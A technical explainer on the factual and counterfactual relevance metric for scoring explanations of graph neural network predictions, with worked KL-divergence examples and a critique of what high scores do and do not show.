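# Factual and counterfactual relevance metrics for explanations of model decisions

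## Factual and counterfactual explanations of a model's decision

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of AI research that tries to explain why a trained model produced a particular output. Deep neural networks compute their outputs from millions of learned parameters, often many more, and people can't tell from those numbers why a network made a decision. An explanation method takes the trained model, one input and the model's output on that input, and returns something short enough for a person to follow. This can be a set of importance scores for the input's features, a subset of the input (e.g., a few words from a film review), or a changed copy of the input on which the model decides differently.

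Some methods return two explanations for one decision. A *factual explanation* is the part of the input that the method keeps because that part supposedly produces the decision. A *counterfactual explanation* is an altered input on which the model should decide differently. If a bank's model refuses a loan, the factual explanation might be the applicant's income and debts, and the counterfactual explanation might be the same application with smaller debts, which the model would approve.

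Factual and counterfactual relevance metrics use the model's own outputs to score a pair of explanations, one factual and one counterfactual. *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the metric of that name for models that classify the nodes of a graph. A good pair should reflect the model's reasoning and contrast it with an alternative, but it is far from obvious that a high score is evidence of either.

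### Why explanation methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One recalled a loan denial where one method treated a bankruptcy as a factor for the denial and another treated it as a factor against it. A separate online study asked 24 data scientists how they resolved such conflicts. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

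Much of the conflict arises because the methods compute different quantities. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace it to choices that users rarely see, such as how a method defines the absence of a feature. Suppose a model's loan score rises in proportion to salary, and an applicant earns exactly the average. A method that represents a missing salary as zero attributes a large contribution to salary, while one that uses the population average attributes none, because replacing this applicant's salary with the average doesn't change the score. Both calculations are correct for this model, so Sarpong and Commey hold that the question of which method is correct is usually ill-posed.

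Counterfactual explanations also vary by algorithm. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows ten counterfactual algorithms producing widely different explanations for a single case from an Australian credit dataset, because each sets up the search for an alternative differently. These explanations may all be correct. For example, a larger income and a smaller debt may each be enough to turn a refusal into an approval.

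Knowing the correct explanation of a decision would settle some of these disputes, but evaluators rarely know it. They would already have to understand the model's internal reasoning, and then nobody would need the explanation method. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* goes further and denies that a single true internal reason generally exists. Even if that is so, an explanation that attributes a decision to a feature the model never reads is wrong under any definition. Evaluators can still test an explanation against the model's behaviour, usually by changing the input and observing the output.

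### Faithfulness and plausibility

Such tests concern *faithfulness*, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model relies on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. A convincing explanation can be completely unfaithful. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that sounds reasonable but has nothing to do with how the model reached the prediction. The judge would be better off with no explanation, or with one that was visibly bad.

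Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon make better decisions because they learn that highlighted punctuation signals an error, yet every explanation misreports what the model used. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

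*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses this distinction, along with Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness comes in degrees. It also requires that a check be able to refute the explanation. This requirement matters for any metric, because a test that every explanation passes gives no information about any of them.

Faithfulness can, however, be defined in more than one way. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compared three established criteria and proved that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. They consider the general requirement incompletely specified, so an evaluator must first decide what the explanation claims about the model, which altered inputs bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. Users of a faithfulness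 score therefore need to know which version of faithfulness it measures.

### Graph neural networks and a small example

Liu and colleagues defined their metric for graph neural networks (GNNs), models that predict from a set of nodes and the links between them. The nodes may be the atoms of a molecule, the members of a social network or the papers in a citation network. In each layer of a GNN, every node receives a message from each of its neighbours. The network combines these messages, for instance by summing or averaging them, and a learned function turns the result into a new description of the node. After two layers, a node's description depends on nodes up to two links away, and each further layer extends that distance by one link. The network uses the last description to compute a probability for each possible label. One common test case is Cora, a citation network in which the task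 is to assign each paper to one of seven research topics. In *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks*, Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias (2026) count 2,708 papers and 5,278 citation links in Cora.

Mixing information across many neighbours makes the predictions accurate but hard to follow. When *GNNExplainer* (2019) appeared, no method existed for explaining them. Since then, the usual explanation has been a subgraph containing the node in question and a few of the nodes and links around it. Liu and colleagues also limit the number of nodes and forbid cycles, because a cycle can lead to circular reasoning. In their example, Alice is a database researcher because she cited Bob, who is a database researcher because he cited Alice.

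A small made-up example shows how the definitions work. A GNN labels a paper "databases" based on its links to three other papers, a, b and c. Papers a and b are both about databases, and either one is enough for the label. Paper c contributes little. Only the links change, and the paper being classified always stays in the graph. All other topics are grouped as "other", so the label is "databases" whenever its probability exceeds one half.

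| Linked papers the model receives | Probability of "databases" | Label |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (the full input) | 0.90 | databases |
| a, c | 0.85 | databases |
| b, c | 0.85 | databases |
| b | 0.80 | databases |
| c | 0.30 | other |

The *original prediction* is the set of class probabilities on the full input, here 0.90 for "databases" and 0.10 for "other".

A part S of the input x is *sufficient* if the model gives the same label on S alone as on the full input, so that f(S) = f(x). Paper b meets this condition, with a probability of 0.80. A stricter definition requires the same probabilities, not just the same label. Paper b falls somewhat short of that, and sufficiency becomes a matter of degree. The set {a, c} is also sufficient, so one explanation method might return {b} and another {a, c}. Both would be correct about the model, even though they have no paper in common.

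A part S is *necessary* if removing it from the full input x changes the prediction, i.e., if f(x without S) ≠ f(x). Paper b is not necessary, because the model still has a when b is removed, and the probability only falls from 0.90 to 0.85. Paper a is not necessary either, for the same reason. Removing both lowers the probability to 0.30 and changes the label, so {a, b} is necessary although neither paper is necessary by itself. Such redundancy is common in real inputs, where several words or links support the same prediction, and it is one reason why sufficiency and necessity need separate tests.

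The input {c} is a counterfactual explanation because the model gives it a different label. Liu and colleagues construct their counterfactual by deleting something from the factual explanation, so {b, c} could be the factual explanation and {c} its counterfactual, with b as the difference. A counterfactual can also add something to the input. Villia and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether two drugs are safe to take together. If the model classes drugs A and B as safe, a counterfactual might add a link for an interaction between A and another drug, C, that changes the prediction to a warning. This explanation would be useful to a patient who already takes C, but a method that only makes deletions could not produce it.

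A counterfactual is *valid* if the model gives it a different label, or the requested label if the user asked for a particular one. This is a weak requirement, because a small change in the model's probabilities can be enough to change the label. In Villia and colleagues' tests on Cora, CF-GNNExplainer changed the predicted label of every paper by deleting an average of 2.73 links, but the probability of the original label fell by an average of only 0.137. Many of the original predictions must have been close to a tie.

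The specific alternative in a question of the form "why this rather than that?" is the *foil*. The term comes from work on human explanation, and *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) distinguishes a foil, which is another outcome, from a counterfactual, which alters the cause. Suppose someone asks why Elizabeth opened the door. "She was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that equally well. In the citation example, a reader who asks why the paper is labelled "databases" rather than "machine learning" has named "machine learning" as the foil. An altered input that changes the label to "robotics" would be a valid counterfactual if nobody had asked for a particular label, but it would not answer this reader's question.

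### Why neither half is enough

A method that looks only for sufficient parts can succeed by returning the full input, which always gives the original prediction. In the example, {a, b, c} matches that prediction exactly at 0.90 and beats every smaller set in the table, but it doesn't show which papers mattered. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, describe a milder form of this problem in chemistry. A GNN predicts that a molecule is mutagenic (causes genetic mutations), and the known cause is a nitrobenzene group, a ring of carbon atoms with a nitrogen and two oxygens attached. A search for a sufficient subgraph finds this group but also includes bonds from other carbon rings, because the search has no penalty for extra bonds.

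A search for necessary parts has the opposite problem: it returns only part of the cause. In the same molecule, it returns three bonds of the nitrobenzene group. These bonds are necessary, because deleting them breaks the group and the model no longer predicts mutagenicity. But a chemist who saw only those bonds would not learn that the whole group is responsible.

Limiting the size of an explanation helps with only the first fault. Tan and colleagues therefore look for the smallest possible subgraph that passes both the factual and counterfactual tests. Their counterfactual test deletes the subgraph from the whole graph, whereas Liu and colleagues delete a piece from the explanation. These deletions can give different results when the input contains redundant evidence. For example, deleting b from the explanation {b, c} changes the label, but deleting b from the whole input {a, b, c} does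 not.

### The metric's place in the VXAI review

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of the evaluation of explainable AI (VXAI), is the most extensive catalogue of such measures. It covers measures that a computer can calculate and leaves out studies with human participants. From 1,459 papers, the reviewers kept 362 that proposed an original measure or a variant of one, and sorted the measures into 41 groups. They classified each group by the quality it is meant to capture, the type of explanation it suits, and how far it intervenes in the model or the data.

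"(Counter-)Factual Relevance" is number 19 of the 41. Dembinsky and colleagues file it under fidelity, their word for faithfulness, and under example explanations, where the explanation is itself an input the model can process. They class it as model observation, which means it needs the model's outputs but no access to its parameters. They summarize the calculation as comparing the model's outputs on the factual and the counterfactual explanation with the original prediction, taking the difference, and dividing by the distance between the two explanations. They add that the metric could be extended from graphs to other kinds of input. Validity has a separate entry, with 18 sources.

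The review, whose last database search was in January 2025, lists only one paper that proposed a version of counterfactual relevance, by Liu and colleagues. Seven other groups of metrics also have a single source paper, and the median is five. The largest group, which compares explanations with annotated or artificially constructed answers, has 119. These figures count only original proposals, not later uses, so they do not measure popularity.

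Dembinsky and colleagues generously interpret a high score as a sign that both explanations are informative, the factual one because it preserves the original reasoning and the counterfactual one because it shifts the decision appropriately. They classify the metric under fidelity based on its purpose, as they ran no experiments on how the metrics behave. They also warn that a measure becomes less useful as a check once a method optimises for it, which many counterfactual methods do. Liu and colleagues' own algorithm searches for pairs with a faithful factual explanation and a counterfactual relevance as large as possible in absolute value, so high scores for its output mainly show that the search succeeded.

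## How the relevance score is computed

To calculate the score, Liu and colleagues run the model separately on the full input, the factual explanation and the counterfactual explanation. They then compare the class probabilities for each explanation with those for the full input.

### Comparing two predictions

The comparison rests on *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Write P for the original prediction and Q for the prediction on an altered input. For each class, take the natural logarithm of P's probability divided by Q's, multiply it by P's probability, and add up the results:

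KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(class) × ln( P(class) / Q(class) )

This sum is the average amount by which a class's log-probability under P exceeds its log-probability under Q, with each class weighted by its probability in P. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

In the citation example, the original prediction is 0.90 for "databases" and 0.10 for "other". When the model receives only paper c, it predicts 0.30 and 0.70. The KL divergence is 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.30) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.70) = 0.794. Swapping the two predictions gives 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.90) + 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.10) = 1.033. Because these values differ, KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, although *Explaining GNN over Evolving Graphs using Information Flow* (2021) calls it one. That paper traces its use for judging approximations to Suermondt's 1992 doctoral thesis on explaining Bayesian networks,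 which Liu and colleagues also cite.

Liu and colleagues add the divergences in both directions instead of choosing one, which gives the *symmetric KL divergence*, here 0.794 + 1.033 = 1.827. Each class now contributes (P − Q) × ln(P/Q). The two factors always have the same sign, so no class can cancel out another.

With two classes there is a shortcut. Let p and q be the probabilities of the first class under P and Q. The first class contributes (p − q) ln(p/q), and the second contributes (q − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)). Collecting the logarithms gives

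symmetric KL = (p − q)(logit p − logit q), where logit p = ln( p / (1 − p) )

For paper c alone, this is 0.60 × (2.197 + 0.847) = 1.827, as before. A model with more classes needs the full sum. The example groups all the other topics as "other", which can hide shifts among them. Calculating with separate topics could therefore give a larger divergence, but never a smaller one.

The divergence uses logits, so a given change in probability counts for more near 0 or 1. A rise from 0.90 to 0.99 gives a divergence of 0.216, while a fall from 0.90 to 0.81 gives 0.067. An explanation therefore also counts as a poor match if the model is more confident on it than on the full input.

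### From divergence to relevance

The *factual score*, ν, is the negative of the symmetric KL divergence between the original prediction and the prediction on an altered input. Higher values are better. A score of zero means the two predictions match perfectly, and there is no lower limit. Liu and colleagues also compute ν for the counterfactual explanation, despite the score's name.

Take {a, c} as the factual explanation and {c} as the counterfactual.

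| Input | Probability of "databases" | Symmetric KL divergence | ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} (the full input) | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| {a, c} (factual) | 0.85 | 0.05 × (2.197 − 1.735) = 0.023 | −0.023 |
| {c} (counterfactual) | 0.30 | 0.60 × (2.197 + 0.847) = 1.827 | −1.827 |

*Counterfactual relevance*, μ, is the difference between the two values of ν, divided by the size of the difference between the two inputs:

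μ = ( ν(factual) − ν(counterfactual) ) / (number of elements removed)

The sets {a, c} and {c} differ only by paper a, so μ = (−0.023 + 1.827) / 1 = 1.80. If {b, c} is instead the factual explanation and {b} the counterfactual, the removed paper is c, which matters little. The model still gives "databases" a probability of 0.80, ν for the counterfactual is −0.081, and μ is only 0.058.

For the same change in ν, the divisor gives a smaller removal a higher score, which is why Liu and colleagues include it. If the full input were the factual explanation and {c} its counterfactual, the difference in ν would be 1.827, slightly more than before, but μ would fall to 0.91 because this counterfactual removes two papers. Liu and colleagues add that the divisor prohibits counterfactuals that remove everything except the node in question, though it only lowers their scores.

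The paper doesn't specify whether "size" means the number of nodes or links, but under its rules both counts fall by the same amount. A connected graph without cycles always has one fewer link than nodes, and the search shrinks one such graph to a smaller one, so it removes equal numbers of both.

μ is negative when the counterfactual matches the original prediction better than the factual explanation does. The search for explanations uses the absolute value of μ, which treats that case as a success too.

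The signed version also connects the score to feature attribution. Liu and colleagues average the μ of one removed piece over all the explanations that contain it, and call the result the piece's Shapley value, after a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. But Shapley's formula weights groups differently depending on their size, so an average with equal weights is closer to the Banzhaf value, a related game-theory measure.

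There is no agreed threshold for a good μ. Dembinsky and colleagues note that few explanation metrics have clear thresholds, and the original experiments are the best available guide to the scale. Liu and colleagues explained the predictions of a two-layer GNN on nine datasets. On Cora, the explanations from their own search had an average ν of −0.049 and an average relevance of 0.467, compared with −0.196 and 0.240 for explanations built from randomly weighted links. Across all datasets and methods, average relevance ranged from 0.061 to 1.260, so the 1.80 in the made-up example would be unusually high.

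They always report ν alongside μ, and their algorithm, GNN-MOExp, uses both. It lists the candidate pairs for a node, ranks them once by ν and once by the absolute value of μ, and picks the pair with the lowest sum of ranks. They rejected a weighted sum of the two scores because the weight is hard to set. Using ranks also avoids the problem that the two scores have different ranges, which vary from node to node.

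### The original constraints

Liu and colleagues score only pairs in which the counterfactual is a strict subgraph of the factual explanation and still contains the node being classified. The two then differ only in the part that was removed, so if the prediction changes, that part is the likely cause. A strict subgraph is missing at least one element, so the divisor can't be zero.

The factual explanation must be small because people can hold only a limited amount in mind, a point for which Liu and colleagues cite George Miller's 1956 paper on the "magical number seven". In the main experiments, the explanation has at most four nodes, including the one being classified. In their tests on Citeseer, another citation network, larger explanations had better values of ν but lower counterfactual relevance.

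It must also be connected, because messages in a GNN travel only along links, so a detached piece cannot affect the prediction. In *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks*, Su, Duta and colleagues (2024) studied hypergraphs, in which one link can join any number of nodes. They found that several simple explanation methods often selected pieces with no connection to the node in question.

Finally, the factual explanation must contain no cycles, to prevent circular reasoning such as the argument about Alice and Bob. This makes sense for citations but less so for molecules. The nitrobenzene group in Tan and colleagues' example contains a ring of carbon atoms, so the rule would exclude the correct explanation. *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) lists the ban on cycles as a limitation, along with the size fixed in advance and the requirement that the counterfactual be part of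 the factual explanation. *COMBINEX* (2025), which introduces a counterfactual method that changes both links and node features, also objects to the ban on cycles and the fixed size.

The constraints make the search practical. GNN-MOExp starts from the node being classified and adds one neighbouring link at a time, storing each ν so it never computes the same value twice. On Cora and Citeseer, the search averaged at most three seconds per node on an ordinary computer.

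### Tables, images and text

The VXAI review suggests that μ could be extended beyond graphs. However, its online catalogue doesn't specify which distance to divide by or how to remove part of an input that isn't a graph, and both choices affect the result.

Removal is straightforward for a GNN, which accepts graphs of any size. A model trained on tables with ten columns needs ten values, and an image model needs a colour for every pixel, so the evaluator has to fill in whatever was removed. Text models accept shorter inputs, but deleting a word can make the sentence ungrammatical. Common substitutes are zero, the column's average, a grey or blurred patch, and a special mask word. The choice between zero and the average can decide whether a feature appears to matter, as in the earlier example of the applicant with an average salary.

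Another option is to draw the missing values at random. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, draws node features from their overall distribution in the dataset so that the altered inputs resemble the original data. However, the kept and drawn values may form a combination that never occurs in practice, and the model's output on such an input may be a poor guide to its normal behaviour.

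Random draws also produce several predictions that must be combined into one ν. Suppose the original probability is 0.90 and two draws give 0.90 and 0.30. Averaging the predictions first gives 0.60 and a ν of −0.54, while computing ν for each draw and then averaging gives −0.91. Averaging the predictions first never gives a lower ν than averaging the ν values, so it makes explanations look more faithful.

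The choice of distance can reverse a ranking. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan with probability 0.90. The factual explanation keeps the applicant's income and debts and sets every other column to its average, which lowers the probability of refusal to 0.85. Two counterfactuals start from this explanation, and each lowers the probability to 0.30. The difference in ν is 1.80 for both, so only the divisor, the distance, can make their scores differ. One reasonable distance is the number of features changed. Another is the total change in standard deviations, which are 20,000 for income and 10,000 for debts.

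| Counterfactual | Features changed | Total change in standard deviations | μ per feature | μ per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 20,000 higher | 1 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| Income 5,000 higher, debts 5,000 lower | 2 | 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75 | 0.90 | 2.40 |

The first counterfactual scores higher if the evaluator counts the changed features, and the second if the evaluator measures the size of the changes. The count suits a reader who wants a short explanation, whereas an applicant who has to make the changes may care more about how large they are. Neither distance is correct in general. With a distance in standard deviations, μ grows without limit as the distance approaches zero, which can't happen with a count because it is always at least one.

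The same problem arises in networks where one link can join more than two nodes. *Counterfactual Explanations for Hypergraph Neural Networks* (Veglianti, Antonelli and Tolomei, 2026) presents two versions of a method that count edits differently. One version detaches the classified node from group links and counts the memberships removed, while the other deletes whole group links and counts the links deleted. Deleting a link that joins five papers is one edit by the second count but removes five memberships, so the choice of count would change μ by a factor of five.

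Scores from different kinds of data are not comparable. Someone evaluating an explanation of an image model who removes a patch of 1,000 pixels might divide by 1,000 pixels or by one patch. A reported μ means little unless the report also states the removal method and the unit of distance.

### Other measures based on KL divergence

Other researchers use KL divergence to measure sufficiency and necessity separately. Su and colleagues adopted it because the usual measure only checks whether the label stays the same, so it cannot distinguish a matching label predicted with 90% probability from one only slightly more probable than the alternatives. On Zoo, a small dataset of animals, a gradient-based method and their own method, SHypX, tied at 0.03 on the label measure but had KL divergences of 0.06 and 0.01, respectively, where lower is better.

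De Luca, Longa and colleagues (2024) used similar measures to train GNNs in *xAI-Drop*. Their method tends to leave out nodes with confident classifications but poor explanations. They define KL-sufficiency as the divergence between the original prediction and the prediction on the explanation alone, and KL-necessity as the divergence after deleting the explanation from the full graph. A good explanation has low KL-sufficiency and high KL-necessity, and they regard only a reasonable trade-off between the two as a sign of quality.

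These measures each use KL divergence in only one direction. De Luca and colleagues put the original prediction first, whereas Su and colleagues put it second. The order can change which explanation scores better. For example, if the original probability is 0.90 and two explanations give 0.99 and 0.75, the divergences with the original first are 0.144 and 0.072, so the explanation giving 0.75 is better. With the original second, they are 0.071 and 0.092, so the one giving 0.99 is better. The symmetric version gives 0.216 and 0.165, which favours the explanation giving 0.75.

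Veglianti and colleagues also put the original prediction second. They compute one divergence for the counterfactual and another for the removed part alone, and report the size of the edit separately. The table below applies the measures to the citation example. For Veglianti and colleagues' measure, deleting a and b from the full input gives the counterfactual {c}.

| Measure | What it compares | Value |
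|---|---|---|
| ν of the factual explanation, Liu and colleagues | {a, c} and the full input, both directions | −0.023 |
| KL-sufficiency, De Luca and colleagues | the full input, then {a, c} | 0.011 |
| KL fidelity, Su and colleagues | {a, c}, then the full input | 0.012 |
| KL-necessity, De Luca and colleagues | the full input, then {b}, which remains without a and c | 0.037 |
| KL fidelity of the counterfactual, Veglianti and colleagues | {c}, then the full input | 1.033 |
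| μ, Liu and colleagues | {a, c} and {c}, each with the full input, per paper removed | 1.80 |

All three measures of the factual explanation show that {a, c} nearly reproduces the original prediction, but they differ on how much a and c matter. KL-necessity is low because paper b is still in the input and supports the label on its own. μ is high because b was never in the explanation, so removing a leaves only c.

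Su and colleagues decided against measuring necessity by deletion in hypergraphs, because an explanation's nodes may also appear in what remains after the explanation is deleted. Instead, they report the explanation's size and its share of the relevant input.

### Use of the score since 2021

Surveys have described counterfactual relevance since 2021, but no published evaluation outside Liu and colleagues' own paper seems to report it. Some of the descriptions are inexact. *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning* (2022) presents GNN-MOExp as a two-stage filter that first rejects explanations with a poor ν and then checks their counterfactual relevance. The algorithm ranks every pair on both scores, and Liu and colleagues offer the two-stage sequence only as a conjecture about how people read explanations. *When Graph Neural Network Meets Causality* (Jiang, Liu and Xiong, 2023) lists counterfactual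 relevance among the metrics for graph explanations but describes only the difference in faithfulness, without the divisor. By that description, the pair {a, b, c} and {c} would score 1.83 instead of 0.91.

Recent studies of counterfactual methods for GNNs use other measures. Villia and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues' paper but compare methods by validity, efficiency, explanation size, whether every edit is needed, and closeness to known patterns in the graph. *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026) reports validity, fidelity, sparsity and the number of calls to the model. *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) measures the size of explanations and whether they remain valid after noise is added.

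This is probably partly because many newer methods alter the full input and return no factual explanation, so there is nothing for the first half of μ to score. Some also add links, and a counterfactual with new links cannot be a subgraph of the original input. *A Completion-Aware Framework* counts additions and removals together as the size of an explanation, and μ could use the same count. An evaluator could then treat the full input as the factual explanation. The full input's ν is zero, so μ would reduce to the counterfactual's symmetric KL divergence divided by the number of edits.

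Separate measures do have an advantage over such a ratio, because they let readers decide whether more successes justify larger edits. On one dataset in *Beyond Edge Deletion*, a method called XPlore changed the model's prediction every time, while another, RSGG-CE, did so in 68% of cases. But XPlore scored 2.71 on sparsity and RSGG-CE scored 0.31, where lower means smaller edits.

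## What a high relevance score does and does not show

Dembinsky and colleagues take a high μ to mean that the factual explanation preserves the model's original reasoning and that the counterfactual shifts the decision. The formula guarantees neither, because its subtraction and division both lose information necessary for this interpretation.

### What the subtraction hides

A pair of explanations can score higher than another even if its factual explanation is much worse. In the citation example, the original prediction was 0.90 for "databases", the model gave 0.85 on the factual explanation and 0.30 on the counterfactual, and μ was 1.80. Suppose the original prediction is the same for a second pair that also differs by one paper, but the model gives 0.55 and 0.02. The second factual explanation barely keeps the label, and its ν is −0.35 × (2.197 − 0.201) = −0.70, about thirty times the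 first pair's −0.023. The counterfactual's ν is −0.88 × (2.197 + 3.892) = −5.36, so μ is −0.70 + 5.36 = 4.66.

μ can be high even when the model does not give the factual explanation the label being explained. If the model gives 0.40 and 0.02, it classifies both inputs as "other", but μ is still 4.06.

A high μ guarantees that the counterfactual has a low ν, meaning its prediction is far from the original one, but it guarantees nothing about the factual explanation. No ν can be above zero, so if μ is 4 and the two inputs differ by one element, the counterfactual's ν must be −4 or lower.

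Other scores built as a difference share this weakness. *Delta fidelity* is the change in the output when the explanation is deleted minus the change when only the explanation is kept. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) uses it for teams of robots and other agents. A common alternative is the harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either of its inputs is low. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) describes one such score, the *characterization score*, as analogous to combining precision and recall. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) defines faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, which is zero unless both are above zero.

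These scores are computed by deleting the explanation from the full input, but their formulas also work for a factual explanation and its counterfactual. The harmonic mean below combines one minus the factual explanation's change in probability with the counterfactual's change in probability.

| Probability on the factual explanation and the counterfactual | μ | Difference of the two changes | Harmonic mean |
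|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 and 0.30 | 1.80 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.55 and 0.02 | 4.66 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 and 0.02 | 4.06 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

With plain probabilities, the first two pairs score almost the same, so much of the gap in μ comes from the logarithm, which gives great weight to a probability near zero. The harmonic mean is only a partial remedy, because it still puts the second pair slightly ahead. It protects against a half that fails almost completely, but 0.55 is only a mediocre match.

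### The absolute value

The search by Liu and colleagues uses the absolute value of μ, so swapping the two explanations does not change its objective. Suppose the model gives "databases" 0.30 on the factual explanation and 0.85 after one paper is removed. The supposed factual explanation then has the wrong label and the supposed counterfactual has the original one, but the absolute value of μ is still 1.80, the same as for the good pair.

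The counterfactual must be the smaller of the two graphs, so the search can't exchange just any pair. The reversed case still arises when the removed paper is evidence against the label. Other papers may outweigh it in the full input, but it can dominate in a small explanation, where removing it restores the original prediction.

Liu and colleagues justify the absolute value by saying that it measures how much the removal changes the prediction. They argue that when it is large, the removed part is probably the cause of the prediction on the factual explanation. That is reasonable, since evidence against a label is also a cause. But the prediction on the factual explanation may differ from the original prediction, which is the one that needs explaining.

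A changed label does not guarantee a high score either, because μ compares each prediction only with the original. Suppose the original prediction is 0.80 for databases, 0.10 for machine learning and 0.10 for robotics. The factual explanation gives 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, and the counterfactual gives 0.20, 0.10 and 0.70. The removal has changed the label from machine learning to robotics, but μ is zero because both predictions are equally far from the original. μ equals the divergence between the two predictions, per element removed, only when the factual explanation's prediction exactly matches the original.

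Liu and colleagues also caution that the removed part may not be the only or true cause, because of *confounders*, variables that influence both a cause and its effect. In a two-layer GNN, for example, the classified node's own features affect both its neighbour's description and its own final description. This worry seems overstated for the calculation itself, because the evaluator experiments on the model by deleting a paper and running the model again, so the deletion did cause the difference in output. It is less certain that the paper has the same influence when the rest of the input is present.

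### Relevance and a change of label

A high μ doesn't mean that the decision changed, even with a perfect factual explanation. Suppose ν is zero for the factual explanation and the counterfactual removes one element.

| Original probability | Probability on the counterfactual | μ | Does the label change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.60 | 1.63 | no |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.63 | no |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.0016 | yes |

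The only counterfactual that changes the label scores about a thousand times lower than the others. In the second row, the removal makes the model more certain of its original label, and the score is the same as in the first row because the divergence is symmetric.

The better answer depends on the question. A refused applicant wants to know what would get the loan approved, and a fall in the probability of refusal from 0.99 to 0.60 leaves the refusal in place. A developer who wants to know what the model relies on learns more from that fall than from a change of two percentage points at a near tie. μ is suited to the developer's question, so a high value doesn't show that the decision has shifted appropriately unless the label is checked separately.

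The scale also has no upper limit. If the original probability p stays fixed while the counterfactual's probability q approaches zero, the divergence (p − q)(logit p − logit q) grows like −p ln q. With p = 0.90, it is 6.05 at q = 0.01, 8.18 at 0.001 and 10.27 at 0.0001. The label is "other" in all three cases, and few people would care about the difference between the last two, but dividing q by ten again still adds about 2.07.

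A single extreme case can dominate an average. If 99 nodes have a μ of 0.10 and one has 10.27, the mean is 0.20, twice the typical value. If a program rounds a probability to exactly zero, the divergence is infinite. An evaluator can replace zeros with a small number, but the divergence then depends on that number. It is 14.4 with 10⁻⁶ and 26.8 with 10⁻¹².

### Causes that act together

Dividing by the number of removed elements makes small removals look better and can hide causes that involve several elements. An example from Shanklin and colleagues shows how this can happen in US lending, where lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons. A short credit history and high use of available credit together raise the log-odds (logit) of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

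To calculate μ, suppose that the log-odds start at 3.5, that the lender refuses anyone above zero, and that the full application serves as the factual explanation. Correcting credit use alone removes the whole joint effect, which lowers the log-odds to −0.5 and gives a μ of 2.37. Correcting credit history as well changes nothing more, so μ falls to 1.19. Late payments score 1.04 and inquiries 0.60. Credit use alone scores highest, so a reader would not learn that the penalty required both credit use and credit history.

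This may be the best answer for an applicant, because one correction is enough for approval. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that does worse here. It uses a form of Shapley value that splits the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. If the credit use figure were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Shanklin and colleagues also consider a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so testing the factors one at a time shows no effect from either. Computing μ for the removal of both factors can reveal such a cause, but the score is halved. Suppose a model gives the label "databases" a probability of 0.90 based on three linked papers. Two of the papers carry the same evidence, so removing either one changes nothing. Removing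 both lowers the probability to 0.40 and changes the label, with a μ of 1.30 / 2 = 0.65. Removing the third paper lowers the probability only to 0.55 and doesn't change the label, yet its μ is higher, at 0.70.

### Very small changes to continuous inputs

If the difference in ν stayed fixed, μ would grow without limit as a continuous distance approached zero. But in a model whose output varies smoothly, the difference in ν shrinks with the distance.

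Write D for the symmetric KL divergence from the original prediction, so that D = −ν, and move the counterfactual away from the factual explanation in a fixed direction. At distance t,

μ(t) = ( D(t) − D(0) ) / t

As t approaches zero, this ratio approaches the slope of D at the factual explanation. If the factual explanation matches exactly, D(0) is zero. D is never negative, so this point is a minimum and its slope is zero. Near that point, D grows roughly in proportion to t², and μ shrinks in proportion to t. If the match isn't exact, the slope is usually nonzero, so μ approaches a nonzero value even as the two explanations become practically identical.

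The table shows this for an original probability of 0.90, assuming that the log-odds fall by one for each unit of distance.

| Distance t | μ if the factual explanation gives 0.90 | μ if it gives 0.85 | μ if it gives 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 1.17 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 1.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 0.0009 | 0.11 | 0.85 |
| limit as t approaches 0 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

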